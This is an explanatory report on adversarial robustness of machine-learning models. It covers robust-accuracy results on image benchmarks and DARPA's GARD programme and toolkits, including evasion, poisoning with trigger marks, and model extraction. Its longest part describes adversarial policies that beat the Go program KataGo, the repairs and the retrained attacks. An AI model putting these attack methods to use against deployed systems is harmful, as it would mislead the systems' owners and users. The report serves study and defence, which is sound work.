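Open research worked about as well here as its supporters could hope, at least within the leaderboard, but the correction hasn't reached everyone who uses the numbers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%. That figure means the network misclassifies 1,832 pictures under attack out of the 9,360 test pictures it gets right when they are unaltered. The corrected count is 2,050.

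### From 44% to 74%

A network by Bartoldson and colleagues tops the corrected CIFAR-10 list, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It classifies 9,368 of 10,000 pictures correctly but misclassifies 1,997 of those under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June.

The best robust accuracy rose quickly at first, from Mądry and colleagues' 44% in 2017 to almost 66% in October 2020, then gained another eight points over the following four years. The leading networks still use variants of PGD training, and much of the improvement came from training them on more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers used image generators to produce more in the same style. Some entries in 2021 used a million generated images, some in 2023 used 50 million, and the current leader uses 300 million.

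*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a newer, higher result of 76.63% for a network that behaves randomly, tested with a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 runs. This does not displace the 73.71%, because the leaderboard's rules exclude such networks and Croce and colleagues warned that this kind of averaging is sometimes too weak a test. The result might hold up, but other people need to attack the network before anyone can assume so.

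Other recent work aims to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses a less compute-intensive form to bring a small network to 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about as good as the full multi-step method achieves at that size. Seven years earlier, that score would have been close to the state of the art for much larger networks.

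### Where the curve flattens

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For pictures of perfect quality it is

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments (*α* here has nothing to do with the step size of PGD). Larger networks shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but *E* stays however much anyone spends. They converted that remaining loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%.

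The formula was useful in the short run because it indicated that earlier developers had trained overly large networks on too few pictures. A network with less than a third as many weights as the previous leader, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored about a point higher. More computation then produced the 73.71% score.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Their own record had taken a little over 10²¹. They concluded that bigger machines would not be enough without better algorithms. The estimate could easily be wrong, because it extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude, and it applies only to one family of networks and one way of training them.

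The ceiling of 90% turned out to reflect flaws in the attacked pictures rather than the limits of networks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four named the correct category, or if one of the humans did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 pictures were invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the humans made the same mistake as the network.

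So a change of eight steps out of 255 can alter the right answer, much as the heaviest damage in ImageNet-C can. The pictures that the network got right and those that the average human then recognised add up to 90.46%, very close to the ceiling in the formula. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%.

The human figure is uncertain. It comes from three researchers who knew what they were looking for, and it assumes that people would have recognised every attacked picture that the network got right. Also, no one designed the perturbations to fool people. Still, the average human recognised about 64% of the pictures that the network misclassified, so unrecognisable pictures explain only part of the gap.

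### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones, and papers about them rarely state how many more. Bunzel took the accuracy of 186 networks from the leaderboard on unaltered pictures and subtracted that of various ordinary networks. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Ranking | Networks | Against the best ordinary network | Against the median ordinary network | Against the same architecture |
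|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have newer designs. It covers only the 90 networks whose architecture had a published score for ordinary training that Bunzel could find. For 94 others he had to use a related architecture, which makes the average gap on CIFAR-100 look larger, at 17.5 points. Comparing each network with the best ordinary one of its own year hardly changes the first column of differences, since ordinary networks had reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 by 2019.

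These averages include many old networks, and the newest entries date from 2024. The current CIFAR-10 leader does better than average, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. That is 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the same leaderboard and 5.8 points below the best ordinary network anywhere. The 1.1-point gap would probably be somewhat larger with equal training data, because the leader trained on hundreds of millions of extra images and the ordinary network did not.

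On harder tasks, defended networks are still much less accurate on unaltered pictures. The leading CIFAR-100 network classifies 75.22% of them correctly, compared with 96.08% for the best ordinary network. At those rates, a company that sorts a million customer photographs a day into 100 categories would make about 209,000 more mistakes a day with the defended network, which would only partly protect it against an attack that might never come.

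### Beyond the limit

The value of that protection depends on whether real attackers would keep to the limit. The attacker in these tests edits a digital file, after the camera and before the classifier, and changes every pixel by a tiny amount. The vandal's stickers cover only a small part of the sign but change those pixels by far more than eight steps. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture to a website can crop it, rotate it or tint it. Neither the stickers nor these edits have to be invisible, because often no person is checking.

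Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Training against one kind of change may give little protection against others. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten CIFAR-10 networks. This is presumably the extra loss when the attacker can choose among several kinds of limit. The figure is rough at best, because the paper's list of the ten networks attaches some scores to the wrong papers.

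In another respect, the test is stricter than reality, because the attacker has the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network without using its weights, it classified 64% of the pictures correctly, compared with 46% when the attack used them. A model with secret weights may therefore do better than its leaderboard score, at least until the weights leak or someone finds a better attack that needs only the outputs.

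Adversarial training also affects how networks perform when no one is attacking them. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on blurred or noisy pictures and on pictures from other collections. But most of them were underconfident. Their confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, though a simple rescaling removed much of the difference. They were also worse at detecting pictures that belonged to none of their categories. A developer who sends doubtful cases to a human would need to check for both problems before switching to such a network.

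Anyone can download many of the networks on the leaderboard, but the CIFAR-10 ones sort thumbnails into ten categories, which few products need. A developer would have to repeat the adversarial training on her own pictures, using several times the usual computation, and choose a limit on image changes that fits the attackers she expects. The leaderboard can help her pick a method that has survived serious attacks, but it doesn't show how many developers have used one.

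## GARD, the US military's open toolkit for testing models

RobustBench ranks finished networks on a few sets of images, but a developer who wants to know whether a sticker could fool her own model needs software that runs attacks on it. The US military helped fund a free toolkit that does this through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency, ran from 2019 to 2024. GARD also aimed to produce defences that work against broad categories of attack, but there is much less public evidence that it succeeded in this.

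### What DARPA asked for

DARPA (2019) announced the programme with the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Most defences of the time dealt with one kind of attack and failed against others. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes growing pessimism in the field. It treats adversarial training as promising but slow, and useless against kinds of changes the developer had not trained for.

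DARPA therefore wanted a theory of why models can be deceived, general defences, and a testbed with realistic scenarios. The work was to take 48 months in three phases, each of which had to include at least one test in the physical world. Every team building defences had to work on still images and on sound or video. An organisation that won a contract to build defences could not also build the testbed, which kept developers from choosing the attacks that would test their own defences.

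The call set no total budget. A University of Maryland team received $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Intel led another team with Georgia Tech under a four-year, multimillion-dollar award. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

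DARPA planned to score each defence from four measurements of accuracy. *N* is the accuracy of an undefended model that nobody attacks, and *P* is its accuracy under attack. *B* is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, for example Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and *M* is the accuracy under attack with the new one. The two main scores are

share of the loss recovered = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

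improvement over the old defence = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*).

| Score to exceed | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss recovered | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Improvement, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Improvement, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 suggest how ambitious this was. The ordinary network there has a *P* of zero, so the leading network recovers 73.71/94.78, or 0.78, of the loss. It improves on Mądry and colleagues' network by a factor of 73.71/44.04, or 1.67. It would have missed both final targets, even though CIFAR-10 is an easier task than GARD's, which called for photographs on the scale of ImageNet. An improvement by a factor of 3 was impossible on CIFAR-10 because it would require 132% accuracy. A factor of 100 is possible only where the old defence gains less than about one percentage point.

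The call also limited how hard the tests could be. GARD was to rely on published attacks, and inventing new ones was out of scope. The testbed team could fit a published attack to a scenario, for example by moving it into the physical world, but the teams building defences would have ample notice of the scenarios. At least as the call describes it, this is closer to a static test than to an adaptive attack.

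### Four threats in one toolbox

According to *GARD*, DARPA's web page for the programme, five organisations produced the public tools: IBM, the security contractor Two Six Technologies, the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.

IBM's contribution, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), is older than GARD. IBM started it in 2018, VentureBeat reports, and Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, credits the programme only with having "made it better" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. ART is a library of ready-made attacks and defences for the programming language Python. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* divides the threats it covers into four kinds:

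- *Evasion* means changing an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Stickers on a road sign are an example, and so are all the attacks on RobustBench.
- *Poisoning* means changing the training data in order to control the model that comes out. Someone might slip mislabelled pictures into the sign reader's training set, so that it later misreads only signs that carry a certain mark.
- *Extraction* means stealing a model by querying it. A competitor could send the sign reader thousands of photographs and train a copy on its answers.
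- *Inference* means using the model to learn about its training data, for instance whether a particular patient's scan was in it.

GARD dealt only with evasion and poisoning, because its call for proposals excluded data theft and privacy attacks. The toolbox therefore covers more than the programme that paid for much of its development.

LF AI & Data, the foundation that now hosts ART, says the toolkit has 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. They work with all the popular frameworks for building models, and with tables, sound and pictures. The main practical benefit is the common format. Once a developer has wrapped her model in it, she can try another attack without writing new software, and a researcher who adds an attack makes it available to everyone else.

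### One run in Armory

ART supplies the attacks, but two laboratories can use the same attack with different settings and get results that nobody can compare. Two Six Technologies built Armory, a testbed on top of ART, to make such tests repeatable. Going by the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* and Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, an evaluation goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer chooses a scenario, which fixes the task and the threat model, and writes a configuration file that specifies her model, the data, the attack and the defence.
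2. Armory starts a container, a sealed package of the software the test needs, so that other people can run it under the same conditions.
3. The model processes the unaltered data, and Armory scores its answers.
4. ART attacks the same data, and Armory scores the answers again.
5. Armory switches on the defence, repeats the test and saves all the scores.

One published run used street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The model had to find objects such as cars and pedestrians in camera images and depth readings. The usual score for this task is *mean average precision*, which ranges from 0 to 1. A model scores high if it finds all the objects, draws its boxes in the right places and reports nothing that isn't there.

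Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports that the model scored 0.90 on 20 unaltered test scenes. The attacker then placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to confuse the model, in each scene and could also falsify the depth readings, apparently by up to three metres. The score fell to 0.50. The model missed 21% of the objects instead of 3%, and it reported about 23 nonexistent objects per picture instead of one. With a defence, the score rose to 0.57, the missed objects fell to 14% and the nonexistent ones fell to about 14 per picture.

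By DARPA's formula, the defence recovered (0.57 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.175 of the loss, well below even the phase 1 target. Under another attack in the same table, the undefended model scored 0.81 and the defended one 0.89, so the defence recovered almost 0.9 of the loss. Someone who ran only this milder attack would have concluded that the defence nearly met the final target.

### Patches in the real world

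A physical patch can be as simple as a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus, an example Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, gave in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). A pattern that works in a digital file may fail once it is printed and photographed at an angle or in poor light, so researchers need pictures of real patches in real places.

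The dataset APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText) provides photographs of such patches for testing object detectors. However, the photographed patches can't be adapted to a new model, and may fail against it simply because they were designed for an older one. DARPA (2021) notes that users can also project things into the scenes in three dimensions. That should let a tester design a new patch for each model without having to print and photograph it.

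Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives results for what appears to be this kind of test, with 100 cases and patches in three sizes. One attack uses PGD, the step-by-step method from RobustBench, but changes only the area of the patch. It got the result the attacker wanted from the detector in 99% of cases, both with and without the reference defence. Even small patches succeeded in 97% of cases. A weaker attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded in 56% of cases without the defence and 61% with it. That difference could easily be chance, but these results don't suggest that the defence helped.

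In other tests, the defence lowered the scores. For an earlier run on simulated street scenes, with camera images only, Armory lists 0.68 for the undefended detector under the weaker attack and 0.66 for the defended one. Without an attack, the defence lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.72. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* covers tracking several objects through a video, also scored from 0 to 1. The undefended tracker scored 0.55 without an attack and 0.48 under the weaker attack. The defended tracker scored 0.42 without an attack and 0.34 under attack.

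The defence in these street tests seems to have been JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and is meant to remove some of the harmful pattern with it. The stronger patch attack cut the undefended tracker's score to 0.32, but the table has no defended result for that attack because Armory's software could not calculate gradients through the compression step. An attacker could still try the kind of workaround that defeated MeanSparse.

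All these defences were baselines, simple methods that the testbed's developers included for comparison, so the results do not show what GARD's research teams achieved. The call required each team's work to be evaluated twice a year. DARPA's programme page lists the public tools but gives no scores for the teams' defences. Without those scores, outsiders cannot tell how close any team came to the targets.

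### Broken defences for practice

According to DARPA, developers of defences often believed that a method would work against a whole range of attacks, only to find that a minor variation defeated it. Google Research's answer was a self-study course built around "test dummies". Each dummy is a defence based on a common idea, and each has a known weakness. A researcher tries to break it, works out why it fails, and can then look for the same weakness in her own work. (Others have since set the exercises for AI agents.)

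The course may have been a better investment than another defence. Armory can make a test repeatable, but it can't detect when a user has chosen an attack too weak for the defence being tested, as AutoAttack was for MeanSparse.

### After the programme

ART has done best of the four products. In July 2020, early in the GARD program, IBM moved it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, so the toolbox never depended on DARPA alone. It is now a "graduate" project there, according to LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home*. IBM has also made it available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

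About 6,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub have bookmarked ART, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 67 releases, about one every five weeks on average. The newest one listed is version 1.20.1. According to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, that version came out in July 2025 and was still current in March 2026. Eight months is a long gap between releases for this project, but it doesn't mean that work has stopped.

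Armory has fared worse. Two Six Technologies stopped developing the original when GARD ended, and archived the code in 2024. The last release, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, fixed one narrow bug. The company has rewritten the testbed as a smaller library, armory-library, which is easier to build into other programs. When Ecosyste.ms last indexed the new library, three people had contributed code over the previous year, and the package had 61 downloads in a month. The abandoned version had 227 in the month before it was last indexed. The new library handles only evasion so far, with poisoning planned, and it requires ART 1.15.1, which is many releases out of date.

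The Pentagon now pays for this work through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that develops software for testing military AI. JATIC helped fund armory-library, and IBM Research built an extension of ART for it called HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. ART is meant to be comprehensive, which makes it hard to use for test engineers who don't specialise in attacks. IBM Research's *Introduction to HEART* explains that HEART instead contains a selection of ART's methods, along with guides and an application for people who do little programming. HEART also follows JATIC's shared conventions, so engineers can use it alongside the programme's other tools. *DATAWorks*, a presentation on the project, mentions drones and surveillance as intended uses. HEART is also open source, so civilian developers can use it.

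### Little evidence from the field

DARPA's own account of GARD is positive. Turek said in March 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. He added that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the parent of JATIC, which could adapt them for military use. The best available defence can still be a weak one, however. Budget documents that DefenseScoop quoted in the same month call current defences brittle, because their developers concentrate on individual attacks and test them poorly. DARPA had made much the same complaint in 2019. (Budget texts may carry over from one year to the next, so this is not necessarily a verdict on GARD's results.)

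Draper had compared GARD with cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them. He thought this openness had improved cryptography. GARD reproduced part of this, since anyone can now attack a model with the same free tools. But cryptographers also have ciphers that have withstood years of public attack and that any developer can adopt. GARD's public record contains no comparable defence that a developer could add to a model and rely on against attacks in general.

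It is also hard to tell whether the tools have made any system in use safer. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, has publicised them, and Intel's *Security in AI* demonstrates how GARD's simulations could help developers test models before deployment. But the military use case in IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* for HEART is fictional, and the entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, has no use cases. There seems to be no public example of a tester who used these tools to find a fault in a deployed model and got it repaired. The armed forces would probably keep such a case secret, and companies rarely publish their internal tests, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody uses the tools this way.

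DARPA itself has questioned how far this research applies outside the laboratory. In March 2025, announcing a new programme called SABER, DARPA (2025) said that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratory conditions, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. Such results do not necessarily show how well the attacks would work in a military operation. In a presentation for prospective contractors, DARPA (2025) went further and described the security risks of battlefield AI in operation as "unknown".

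The risks could be smaller than the Armory results suggest, because an enemy may not have the model's weights and cannot be sure the patch will be clearly visible to the targeted system. They could also be larger, because an enemy can combine a patch with jamming or an ordinary computer intrusion. SABER plans to have a team attack AI-enabled battlefield systems with all of these methods together and test whether that team assesses the systems better than a team without such techniques. GARD could not have determined how large the risks are, because its call for proposals ruled out attacks on military systems.

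## KataGo, a volunteer-trained Go program with a known weakness

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. In 2022, researchers found a way to beat it that a good amateur can copy. Its developer has since trained it to resist the attack, but researchers have beaten the repaired versions too. The attacks, the repairs and the successive versions are all public, whereas armies and companies seldom publish such histories of their own systems.

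David Wu published KataGo in 2019. He trained the early versions privately or with the help of sponsors such as the trading firm Jane Street, according to KataGo's project page. Since November 2020, volunteers have supplied much of the computing power. Their computers play games with the current version and upload them, and the project uses the games to train the next one. According to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people have contributed 106 million training games, and the project has released 958 networks. Only 62 of those people contributed in one recent week, and one person has supplied almost a tenth of all the games.

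### Groups, captures and visits

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour on neighbouring intersections form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging early which groups will survive.

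KataGo makes this judgement with a neural network, which takes a board position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising. The network learned from *self-play*, or games between copies of the program. Before each move, KataGo also explores possible continuations and applies the network to the positions they lead to. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches, and with more visits per move it plays better but takes longer. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for a network from December 2023. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

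### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and would have lost every game against the current KataGo, so it first played early, weak versions, then stronger ones as it improved. These versions were available because Wu publishes KataGo's whole training history.

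The attacker could not use KataGo's weights. It could only run the network on positions and read the predictions, which is close to black-box access.

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo, playing without any search, in 99.9% of games. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then made an ordinary software fix, adding a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

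They trained another attacker against the version with the new rule, and it found a fault in the network itself. In this *cyclic attack*, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and takes away its liberties, while KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the attacker captures the ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

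The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo's strongest network of June 2022, which played with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that the attacker had used 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues later put the figure at 10%.

The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. A person would capture the small group inside the ring while there is still time. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

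KataGo's openness made the attack easier to develop, but the weakness extends beyond open programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have since used cyclic attacks by hand against several more, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt.

### The repair

People had noticed the misjudged rings before anyone built an attacker. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread that RobertJasiek started in 2023, Wu recalled that the weakness was first noticed in about 2020 or 2021. He tried similar positions on other programs at the time, and they made the same mistake. KataGo's training did not include such positions until December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had published a first version of their results. Presumably a misjudgement in rare positions had not seemed urgent until somebody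 used it to win nearly every game.

The report reached the right person without difficulty. Wang and colleagues gave Wu their game records, and he confirmed the weakness himself.

From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played these games to the end and learned from the results, which is a mild form of adversarial training. Wu kept the share small to preserve the program's strength in normal games. Online players then found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added positions with those rings.

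Wu explained in the forum thread that KataGo had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. An attacker could probably still win by making the loss of the ring inevitable well before the capture. He expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions over many successive networks.

By May 2023, the original attacker had stopped working. It lost all 50 games against that month's network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits.

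### Retrained attackers

Wang and colleagues then moved from a static test to an adaptive one by training the original attacker further against the repaired networks for 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day here is a day's work for one Nvidia V100 chip). The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used rings, though it set them up a little differently.

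Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make finding attacks require too much computation. Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first attack, tested networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training. The table gives the results for cyclic attackers, each trained to beat the network in its row.

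| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's training cost, as a share of KataGo's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| June 2022, before the repair | 10 million | 72 | 10 |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |

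The last column compares all of the attacker's training, including what it inherited from earlier attackers, with all of KataGo's. Most of KataGo's training went into playing ordinary Go well, so the figures don't show how the attacker's training compares with the training used for the repair alone.

In February 2024, between the last two networks in the table, Wu did another round of repairs by adding positions from the latest attackers to the training games. This again worked against the attacks he had seen. The attacker that had won 65% of its games against the December network won 3% against the May network at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a bigger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search that superhuman play requires.

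The rise from 27% to 56% could reflect a better attacker or luck in training, so it does not show that KataGo had become easier to beat. The attacker with the oblong ring also did better than its predecessor against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network. A win rate is a lower limit on how well an opponent can do, just as a RobustBench score is an upper limit on a classifier's robustness.

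### Nine rounds

One objection to all this is that KataGo saw too few attacks. Wu used only a small share of the games for them, and new attackers appeared about once a year. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the exchange. They started from the unrepaired network of June 2022 and the original attacker, and went through nine rounds, each with two steps:

1. The defender trained until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
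2. The attacker trained against the new defender, until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its computing budget.

In each round, the defender soon beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it could still beat the older ones. It rarely reached 100%, though, which is odd for a superhuman program facing an opponent that amateurs can beat.

The ninth attacker still won 59% of its games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it was trained with 26% of the computing used to train the defender. Its final attack used a small diamond of stones inside the ring. Over the nine rounds, the attackers had changed the size and position of the ring and what they put inside it. A person would see these as the same trick, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the others, but the network had to learn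 them more or less one at a time.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers that had never played the defenders from the earlier rounds. Training them took 5% and 9% as much computing as training the ninth defender. They won 81% and 91% of their games against that defender when it searched with 512 visits per move, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds therefore protected a program that searches long enough against some new attacks, but not against others, such as the ninth attacker's.

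The computing needed to find attacks limited the number of rounds. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the defence. Finding a new attack in Go with this method takes hundreds of GPU-days, compared with seconds for an image classifier.

The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired network of June 2022 beat the ninth defender in 66% of games, a difference of about 115 points on the Elo scale, which Go and chess players use to compare strength. The loss is fairly small, since KataGo's site estimates that doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 points. But it helps explain why Wu, whose users mostly want a strong program, kept the share of attacked positions so low.

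### A different kind of network

Wu's theory was that the weakness came from how KataGo judged whether a group was safe. KataGo at the time was a *convolutional* network, which evaluates each point of the board from the neighbouring points, layer by layer, so information about liberties and eyes has to travel along a group one step at a time. The network probably learned a local shortcut that almost always works but fails when the group closes into a ring.

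His evidence came from editing positions by hand. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so Wu could see which groups it predicted would survive. He opened and closed connections, filled in eyes, and added or removed liberties. KataGo made the big mistake when he added the connection that turned a group into a ring, but not when a group merely surrounded another one. When RobertJasiek objected that this was guesswork about a black box, Wu agreed that it was definitely not proven.

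Wang and colleagues had also compared the network's internal signals in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. A few of the signals changed sharply at one layer, and adversarial training had altered the same signals in a similar way. They saw this as a starting point for understanding the fault, but correcting it by hand is still a long way off.

If the convolutional design caused the weakness, a different design might not have it. A *transformer*, the type of network used in today's chatbots, lets distant parts of its input exchange information directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go entirely through self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

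The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training this attacker took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer, but nearly all of that had gone into the earlier attack on KataGo. The further training took less computing than training the transformer.

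Mixing the two designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet*, the network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternates transformer and convolutional layers so that it can handle patterns that stretch across the board, including rings. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a purely convolutional network of similar size on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

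The convolutional design is therefore not the whole cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that trains only against opponents that play as it does may never see the positions where that style of play fails.

### Rare positions in many forms

Wu's later explanation, a response to the new attacks, fits this suspicion. Rings rarely come up in self-play, so the network has little data on them, and they come in a vast number of forms. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be in a race for liberties with a group outside, and it may contain another ring. Just ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 combinations, and each can call for different moves.

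Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but KataGo has played millions of them. Wu thinks the lessons from those fights don't carry over well enough to rings. An attacker needs to find only one or two forms that KataGo misjudges and has no reason to look for others once it is winning. That would explain why each repair stopped the known attackers but not the next one.

Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness, the *gift attack*, while looking for a new kind of attack. They started training from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to form rings. The trained attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo plays as if it could capture one stone in return, but that would recreate an earlier board position, which the *superko* rule forbids to prevent endless games. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back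 to life, and KataGo loses the game.

This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using 6% as much computing as KataGo. It became much less effective when KataGo searched more. According to Wu, the mistake unfolds over only two or three moves, so search can catch it fairly easily. The same shape often occurs in normal games where the superko rule makes no difference, and the network seems to have learned to treat it as always harmless. When Wu changed the version of the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

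Wu added examples of the gift to the training games in February 2024, and the attacker then lost all 200 of its games against the May network at 512 visits. A narrow fault like this one may be much easier to remove with examples than a fault with thousands of forms, but this is not certain because Tseng and colleagues did not train another gift attacker against the repaired network. The cyclic repair had looked just as good in May 2023, before anyone tested it with a retrained attacker.

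### The price of an attack

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The original attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days of training, while the three cyclic attackers that later beat repaired networks needed between 3,378 and 4,476, including the training they inherited. The later attackers also won less often. The one that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repairs had left fewer weaknesses for it to exploit.

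For anyone who already has an earlier attacker, however, the computing power needed for an attack has hardly risen. Breaking the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train it. At low search (256 visits), even a new attacker was winning over 60% of games against the ninth defender in the automated exchange after about 500 GPU-days. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired network.

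A person who has learned the trick doesn't need much computing power, either. Pelrine reproduced several of the newer attacks by hand, including the one with the oblong ring and the one against the transformer.

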